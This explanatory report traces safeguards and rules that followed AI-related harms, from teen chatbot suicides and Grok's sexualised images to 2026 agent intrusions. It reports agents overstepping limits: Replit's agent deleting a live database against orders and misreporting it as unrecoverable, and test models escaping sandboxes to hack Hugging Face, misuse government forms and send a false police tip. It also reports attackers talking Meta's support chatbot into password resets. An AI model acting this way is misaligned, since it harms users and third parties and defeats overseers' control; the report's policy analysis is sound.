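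Trump did not revoke the order that created the board, so it still exists, but it has no members. DHS had asked Congress to establish the board in law with *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (DHS, 2023), but Congress did not pass the bill. The seats were still empty in November 2026, when *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) described a week of failures at Microsoft, the aviation regulator and other institutions, which were largely investigating themselves.

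Members of Congress have proposed two replacements. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, would create a board with the power to summon witnesses. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. A bipartisan bill, introduced in the House on 17 November, would place a similar board inside CISA, the arrangement that Greene considers one of the old board's biggest mistakes. Both bills went to committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

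## Safeguards added to AI products after harm to users

AI products usually meet the condition that one actor can switch on a protection for everyone. A chatbot, for example, runs on its maker's own servers, so the maker can change it for every user in an afternoon. After the attack on Change Healthcare, by contrast, thousands of hospitals and clinics would have had to change their logins. Some AI companies responded to harm within days, but others took months or more than a year.

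| Incident became public | Company's change and platform lag | Binding rule and legal lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden robocall, 21 January 2024 | None measured | US ruling on AI voices: 18 days to adoption and entry into force |
| Sewell Setzer's death, 22 October 2024 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s: 13 months | California's SB 243: 12 months to adoption, 14 to entry into force |
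| Replit's deleted database, July 2025 | Replit starts separating test and live databases: days | None |
| Adam Raine's death, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI's parental controls: 34 days; start of age prediction: 5 months | SB 243, already before the legislature: 7 weeks to adoption, 4 months to entry into force |
| Grok's sexualised images, early January 2026 | X restricts edits of real people's photos: about 2 weeks | UK offence, adopted in 2025: about 5 weeks to entry into force |
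| Instagram takeovers, 31 May 2026 | Meta disables its support tool: days | None |

The fastest changes removed a system's access to something, while the slowest depended on distinguishing children from adults, which is harder than changing a setting.

### Character.AI and Sewell Setzer

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, whose lines come from a language model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, used it heavily before he took his own life in February 2024. His death became widely known on 22 October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

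Character.AI's first changes were modest. It had recently added a pop-up that showed a suicide helpline when a user typed certain phrases. On the day Garcia sued, it promised a notice after an hour of chatting and a clearer reminder that the characters are not real people. In December it announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. Children could still hold open-ended conversations with a character, the activity Garcia blamed for her son's death.

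The company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end those conversations for users under 18. It first limited the conversations to two hours a day and removed them by 25 November, though teenagers could still use the characters to make stories and videos. The ban is a mandated default for any account the company identifies as a minor's, because neither the teenager nor a parent can decline it.

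Setzer's death was only one of the reasons. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. By then, more families had sued, the FTC had demanded information from seven chatbot companies in September, and, the day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The 13-month lag therefore reflects the time pressure took to build as much as the time the company took to respond.

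The ban may not outlast Character.AI, which filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records. Chapter 11 lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under court supervision. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions revenue problems as well as the lawsuits. Disney plans to buy some of the assets for $20 million, according to *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (Talk 650 KSTE, 2026).

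Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a bipartisan group of states asked for protections for children in the case, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office warned in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a sale could also expose users' private information. The states had good reason to intervene, because a buyer of the chat service does not automatically inherit a promise that Character.AI made in a blog post and could reopen the service to teenagers unless the court or a law prevented it.

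### OpenAI and Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September. Windows Central's *OpenAI introduces parental controls* connects the timing to the lawsuit.

OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT take effect only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The teenager's account then automatically gets stricter filters, which reduce exposure to graphic content, viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT* reports that parents can turn the filters off but teenagers cannot. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI notifies them if its system detects "acute distress", according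 to the technology site Thurrott. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is notified.

OpenAI's default therefore applied only to teenagers whose parents had sent or accepted an invitation to link accounts, which was optional. Few Twitter users turned on two-factor authentication when it was optional, so most families probably had not linked their accounts.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published on 20 January, describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies the safeguards automatically, with no invitation needed. Teenagers who gave their real age when they signed up already received these safeguards, so the system mainly benefited those who had not. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out how its models should respond to users aged 13 to 17.

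When OpenAI's system cannot determine a user's age, it treats the user as under 18. Adults misclassified this way can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company, according to Android Authority. Suppose the system cannot determine the ages of 1,000 account holders, 200 of whom are teenagers. The default protects all 200 teenagers but inconveniences 800 adults, some of whom will not want to give an outside company their photograph. Treating everyone in this group as an adult would leave the 200 teenagers without the filters. OpenAI's choice seems right given the stakes, but it does not help teenagers whom the system classifies as adults with high confidence.

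There is little public evidence of how well either company's age checks work, and one recent lawsuit raises doubts about ChatGPT's safeguards. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, three months after OpenAI began introducing age prediction. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone after he expressed suicidal thoughts (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI introduced age prediction gradually, so it may not have reached his account.

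### What the companies answered in court

Character.AI and its co-defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims. They also argued that the app was not a product. That distinction matters because the seller of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes without proof that the seller was careless. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

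On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for those about ideas expressed in it. She pointed to the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools. Under that distinction, it is easier to bring a claim over a missing default safeguard than over what a character says.

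The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia ended the case on 15 October. The terms are not on the court's docket. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

In its response to the Raine lawsuit on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it and had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that Raine had told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its filters. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* contrasts this defense with the family's account that OpenAI released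 its GPT-4o model despite concerns about flattery and safety.

Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but they do not rule out that it contributed. The 100 referrals are weaker evidence for OpenAI than they first appear, because the conversation could have stopped at each one and did not. Like Snowflake, OpenAI blamed the user for behaviour that a stricter default might have prevented, in this case by citing its terms of use. A 16-year-old in distress was far less able to protect himself than a company's IT department.

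On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine case among them. Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

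By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to Focal News. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules for products. The families respond that OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety when it designed ChatGPT, and that this choice is a product defect. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

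Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the new suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. A deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so the states may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. The FTC used the same kind of claim against Zoom, and the resulting order did not cover the meeting settings that had caused the public outcry. The states could likewise win without changing the default settings for teenagers.

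### California's SB 243

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, cite it as an example of states legislating on AI while the federal government was removing rules. New York's narrower law on AI companions took effect earlier, in November 2025.

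SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a human-like relationship with the user. Their operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled;
- have a procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing material that encourages suicide, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors, by default and at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
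- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images.

Anyone harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. California's password law gives buyers of insecure cameras no such right, so SB 243 is more clearly binding.

The law's defaults are mild, however. Character.AI had promised a notice after one hour a year before the law passed. The duties towards minors also apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies some reason to avoid checking. The law matters most for smaller operators that had no safeguards and for any company that later wants to drop its own.

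On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He said it might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that it would ban open-ended chat for minors. As with factory passwords, the narrower rule became law, but this time a company soon went further than the law required.

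### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok is the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025 X made it easier to edit other people's pictures with Grok, and users began telling it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes. The results appeared publicly under the women's own posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted pictures of people in swimwear as well as more explicit ones.

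By early January the practice was international news. On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then misuse the feature, but misuse was still possible, and the British government called the change insulting to victims. On 14 January X said it would stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

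Other companies' image generators already refused many such requests, so X had a known fix that it could apply to all its users at once. But reporters found that Grok's separate app and website still produced sexualised pictures of real people after the announcement. Snowflake's first stage had left a similar gap. Like any content rule, a filter also depends on judging each item, and users can reword a request until it gets through.

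The British government could respond quickly because Parliament had already passed two relevant acts. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January under the first, the Online Safety Act. The second, passed in June 2025, made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers did not bring that offence into force until 6 February. The offence applies to the person who makes the image, so it does not by itself oblige X to change Grok. Ministers promised a separate ban on tools designed to undress people in images.

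On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok. On 26 January, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. This question matters more for defaults than the number of images X removed afterwards, because a platform that must assess a feature before launching it has to choose a default before anyone is hurt.

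The main US federal law on such images was already under way. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and they must now take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this requirement.

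The compliance date fell about four months after X's restrictions, but the law had passed the year before, so Grok cannot have caused it. Supporters had campaigned with teenagers such as Elliston Berry, whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her in Texas in October 2023. The law was adopted 19 months after that incident, and the duty on platforms began after 31 months. These lags are approximate because they are measured from one incident, and several other cases also became public before the law passed.

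The removal duty does not require any change to the image generator's settings. A victim must find and report the picture, and by then other people may have saved copies. Civil liberties groups object that a 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete lawful pictures without checking the complaint, a concern that critics of Australia's response to the Christchurch attack shared. A default that stops Grok from making the picture leaves nothing to remove, but if X turns it off, no removal law can provide the same protection.

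### A ruling on AI voices in 18 days

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired someone to make the recording with voice-cloning software.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, announced on 8 February that AI-generated voices count as artificial under a 1991 law restricting calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's ruling took effect at once. Callers generally need a person's consent before using such a voice, so the legal default is that people do not receive these calls.

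The FCC acted quickly because it only had to interpret an existing phrase. It had also started asking for comments on AI and unwanted calls two months before the fake Biden call. The case fits the fifth condition, that a legal power or draft rule already exists, better than almost any other in the table.

But the FCC relied mainly on rules other than this ruling to penalize Kramer. It fined him $6 million for falsifying caller identification, and a phone company that had carried the calls paid $1 million. A caller who already hides his identity may not care much that using a cloned voice is also illegal. The ruling is more likely to influence legitimate businesses, which have customers and which regulators can locate. It also did not change the default settings of the voice-cloning software.

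### Agents with access to data and accounts

AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text or pictures, so their mistakes can directly change files and accounts. Replit sells an agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was testing the agent in public when it deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The agent also reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

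Over the following weekend, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit had started separating development databases, where the agent tries out its work, from the live databases that customers use. He also promised a mode in which people could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Separating test and live databases is a better safeguard than a stronger instruction. The agent processed Lemkin's order not to change anything but failed to follow it. An agent without permission to write to the live database cannot delete the data, whatever text it generates. Software developers had kept test and live data apart for decades, so Replit had a simple fix available. The lag of a few days is measured to the start of the rollout because Masad did not give a completion date. No binding rule followed, and other companies' agents could still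 have access to live data.

Meta's AI support agent caused a larger incident. In December 2025, Meta announced new AI support and simpler account recovery in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, and said its success in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 percent that year in the United States and Canada. In March 2026, Meta extended AI support to all accounts and allowed the AI to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers simply asked Meta AI to give them access*.

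Attackers found that they could ask the chatbot to send a password reset link to their own email address. A bug stopped the system from checking that this address matched the one on the account. Instructions spread on Telegram on 31 May, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported the next day that intruders had defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 17 April, so attackers had more than six weeks before Meta discovered it.

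Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected. It said the number could be lower, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the password resets. Meta did not know whether the intruders had looked at personal information, but they could have obtained private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth.

SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reports that Meta disabled the tool until it could confirm a fix, cancelled the reset links, reset the affected passwords and required a security check for those accounts. Andy Stone, a Meta vice president, said the company had resolved the problem, but Android Authority reported further takeovers after that statement.

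In its notice to Maine, Meta said the support tool had "functioned as intended" and blamed a separate part of its system. That may be technically accurate, since ordinary software should have made the missing check, but it is a weak defence of connecting a chatbot to password resets without making sure the check worked. A human support worker using the same faulty system might also have sent the links, but could not have answered so many requests and might have questioned why a former president's office was using a stranger's email address.

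Two-factor authentication would have stopped most of these takeovers. Meta said an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on a second factor. Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for examining apps' code, disputed this, saying she had lost an account with a second factor turned on. The published changes still left the second factor optional, and Meta planned to send affected users a message recommending that they turn it on. Ring, by contrast, had made it compulsory within weeks of a wave of camera takeovers.

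## Rules that followed the AI agent intrusions of 2026

Replit's coding agent and Meta's support chatbot harmed their own companies' users. In 2026, AI agents also broke into organisations that had no part in running or testing them. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. Five days earlier, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, which no one had yet traced to OpenAI.

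Other developers then reported their own cases, which *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists by date. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet during a security test and hacked another company. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran the tests for both Meta and Google.

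Some of the agents had also used government systems. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June. The portal held no personal records, but Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. The next day, OpenAI said its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign that they had broken in. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. Police in Philadelphia said another Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

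Companies and officials began responding within days. Some of their measures are binding, some are voluntary, and some are what the table calls "asserted", meaning that officials have declared them compulsory without naming a penalty. The day counts in the table run from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Date (2026) | Day | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | House bill for an AI "kill switch" | None unless Congress passes it |
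| 3 August | 13 | Fifteen attorneys general ask OpenAI to keep its records | Asserted |
| 20 August | 30 | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | Binding, for documents only |
| 8 September | 49 | California enacts two AI bills that OpenAI supported | Binding |
| 18 September | 59 | Governor Newsom orders new safety proposals | Binding on state agencies only |
| 26 September | 67 | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | Voluntary |
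| 28 September | 69 | OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary |
| 29 September | 70 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 30 September | 71 | California subpoenas OpenAI | Binding, for documents only |
| 9 October | 80 | White House task force calls incident reporting "not optional" | Asserted |
| 12 November | 114 | Task force officials suggest limiting companies' liability | Advice to agencies |
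| 3 December | 135 | The six companies agree to hire auditors by 31 December (day 163) | Voluntary |

### What OpenAI changed

When OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, it said it was already imposing strict controls on its research systems, although these would slow its research, so its platform lag was close to zero. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, called the intrusion a "warning shot" and listed further changes. OpenAI was isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting their internet access, and using more computing power to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work. It had also locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training.

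These changes are defaults in a slightly different sense, because they set what a model under test can reach unless a researcher gives it more access. Customers never see them. Anyone with a browser could check that Gmail had switched to HTTPS, but the public cannot tell whether OpenAI's test environments are still as isolated as it promised in August. An outside auditor could check, which is one reason so many of the later proposals include auditors.

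The two September measures were more drastic. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models the day after it disclosed the visits to government websites. Two days later, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Both steps slowed the company relative to its competitors, so they are better evidence that it took the problem seriously than a pledge would be. But neither changed a default, and OpenAI could resume training or release the model whenever it chose.

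### Were these ordinary security lapses?

Some industry critics say the companies' own poor security caused many of these incidents, Ortutay reports. Much evidence supports this view. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had given its model internet access. A spokesperson for Irregular said the case involved the same fault in a test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google's model got into one company by guessing passwords and into the other two with login details that somebody had left in a public repository, methods a human intruder could also have used.

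OpenAI's account also describes ordinary management failures. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent had reached the internet when it should not have been able to. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May discovery was, and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face within about a week. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm about a week after that, on 19 July.

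In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins described the disclosure as a PR announcement first and an apology second. A company that sells powerful AI has something to gain from a story about how powerful its AI is. But that motive fits Google's case poorly, since Google confirmed the break-ins only after a newspaper asked. It also does not explain why OpenAI later stopped training its best models.

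Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that people were playing down the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack. Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The strongest evidence for this view is that OpenAI had not given the test environment direct internet access. The models found a flaw that nobody had known about and used it to get out.

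Both views are partly right, and they support different defaults. Denying internet access to a model under test is a single control that is easy to state and cheap to apply, and it would probably have prevented Meta's incident. OpenAI already had a version of this control, so it also needed monitoring that could stop the agents within hours, and managers who understood what their staff had seen in May. A rule that required only the internet restriction would have the same weakness as a ban on shared factory passwords, which would not have stopped the later version of Mirai.

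### Reporting duties that predate the intrusions

No general federal law required OpenAI to make its disclosure. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains which narrower rules might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when certain personal data leaks. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

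Three laws, all adopted before July 2026, deal more directly with AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions.

| Law | Adopted | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
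| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, amended in 2026 | The same, under California's definition | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2024 | A "serious incident" | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |

Under SB 53, an event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four descriptions:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
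2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The Hugging Face intrusion does not clearly fit any description on the list. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third. The second does not fit either, because the law limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth arguably fits, because OpenAI's models got around the company's controls during a test designed to measure their hacking ability rather than to see whether they would deceive the company.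 But OpenAI's lawyers could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not a "deceptive technique", or that the incident did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's law has the shorter deadline but the same gap. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have set an even higher bar, linking safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

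The European definition mostly requires harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 also covers only "high-risk" systems on the EU market, such as software that screens job applicants. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the July intrusion. The act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it uses the same definition of "serious".

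All three laws largely omit near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of these, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Legislators had reasons to set a high threshold for reporting, since a low one could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one count of tens of thousands of incidents at the leading AI companies. That total presumably includes many minor events, and nobody has settled whether repeated instances of the same failure should be counted separately.

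Another weakness of the deadlines is that they don't make companies look for incidents. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline never takes effect for a company that does not look. Google's break-ins became public about four months after they happened, and the Australian one after 98 days. Anthropic found its first three cases only by reviewing its old test runs, which no reporting deadline would have required. Sidhu and colleagues, writing before the July disclosure, had already called the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap.

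The public may learn little even from incidents that are reported to the state. California's emergency office keeps SB 53 reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. SB 53 is binding, but its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the developers it applies to, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Attorneys general and Governor Newsom

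State officials could act quickly because they already had investigative powers. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records and told it that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August. In early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. He issued a subpoena on 30 September, and by then he was referring to "incidents" in the plural. Dempsey thinks much of the official activity since July may come to nothing, but that some of it could have real consequences.

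A subpoena requires a company to hand over evidence but not to change how it tests its models. It can still lead to stronger measures. New York's attorney general got Zoom to keep its meeting defaults by threatening a case she never brought, and a state could seek similar promises from OpenAI. The state would first need to identify a law that OpenAI had broken. Consumer protection law deals mainly with what a company told its customers, but the main victim in July was another technology company. Criminal hacking law is also hard to apply. Hutchins pointed out that it is a crime to hack a website knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended an attack on Hugging Face. Merken and Scarcella suggest that prosecutors could argue instead that a developer had recklessly or knowingly let the misconduct happen.

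Governor Gavin Newsom went beyond investigation. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, reports that on 18 September he told two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He asked them how the state could:

- require outside safety evaluators at AI companies;
- have independent experts verify the safety plans that SB 53 already requires;
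- require a "kill switch" that shuts down certain models in an emergency;
- make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including ones like the recent hacks.

The last request suggests that Newsom also doubted whether SB 53 covers what happened at Hugging Face. The kill switch comes from a bill he vetoed in 2024, and Kuang attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm. This is close to the process Kingdon described, in which supporters of an existing proposal wait for a problem to attach it to.

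Newsom's order binds his agencies but requires nothing of AI companies. He suggested he might call a special session of the legislature to consider the recommendations. His term ends in January 2027, so his successor may have to decide what to do with them.

California passed some binding law in September. OpenAI had supported four state bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and children's use of chatbots. Newsom signed two of them on 8 September, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). California's legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so these were probably well advanced before July. The intrusions may have made them easier to sign, but the 49 days that passed before the signing are not a fair measure of how long it takes to write a law in response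 to an incident.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration had avoided general rules for AI before the intrusions, though it was willing to pressure a single company. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump postponed an order creating a voluntary reporting system for advanced AI releases because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He issued a slimmer order a few weeks later. By mid-June, the government had forced Anthropic to cut off access to one of its most advanced models.

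In August, officials finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sources told Axios that the framework contained no process for companies to tell the public about incidents involving unreleased models (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The Hugging Face intrusion was such an incident. Even the few companies that officials had consulted relied largely on memory for the framework's contents.

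On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order that Trump signed the same day, which told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

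1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

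The accord's structure resembles the orders that the FTC imposed on Zoom and Facebook, which also combined internal programmes with outside checks and, in Facebook's case, an independent board committee. But the accord lacks the parts that made those orders binding. The FTC must approve Zoom's assessor and can seek fines for violations until at least 2041. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the government has set no penalty for failing to do so.

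The administration presented this as a deliberate choice. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the text, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Even so, the companies' public signatures could have some legal effect. If a company told customers that it followed the accord but never hired an auditor, the FTC could accuse it of deception, as it did when Zoom made false claims about encryption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that oversees the accord. But the FTC would need a false statement to act on, and a company can avoid making one by promising little.

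### From "not optional" to limited liability

The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, took a much harder line ten days later, on 9 October. Its leaders declared that notifying the government and repairing the damage "is not optional". Anthropic had told the task force about the visa applications and other misuse of government systems, which the company had discovered in late September. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, print the full statement, which applies to every AI company and warns that the government will not tolerate late reports. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over these firms.

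The statement cites no law and specifies no penalty. It calls reporting a national security obligation and mentions the accord, but none of the accord's four layers requires companies to report incidents to the government, and companies that did not sign it have made no commitments under it. The statement also does not define an incident or set a deadline beyond "immediately". An Anthropic lawyer could work out from SB 53 what the company must send to California and by when, but could not work out from the statement what the task force expects.

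An asserted duty can still change how AI companies behave, because they want government contracts and good relations with officials. Anthropic had already seen in June what the government could do to it. But this pressure depends on who is in office and what else they want from the company, whereas a court has to apply the same statute to every developer.

In the incident that prompted the demand, the State Department did not process any of the visa applications, and nobody had hacked its systems. The technically far more serious break-in at Hugging Face had led to no such demand in 80 days. The government may have reacted more strongly in October because the misuse involved its own systems, or because incidents had accumulated by then.

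The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build a system through which companies can warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Companies would then at least know where to report them. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

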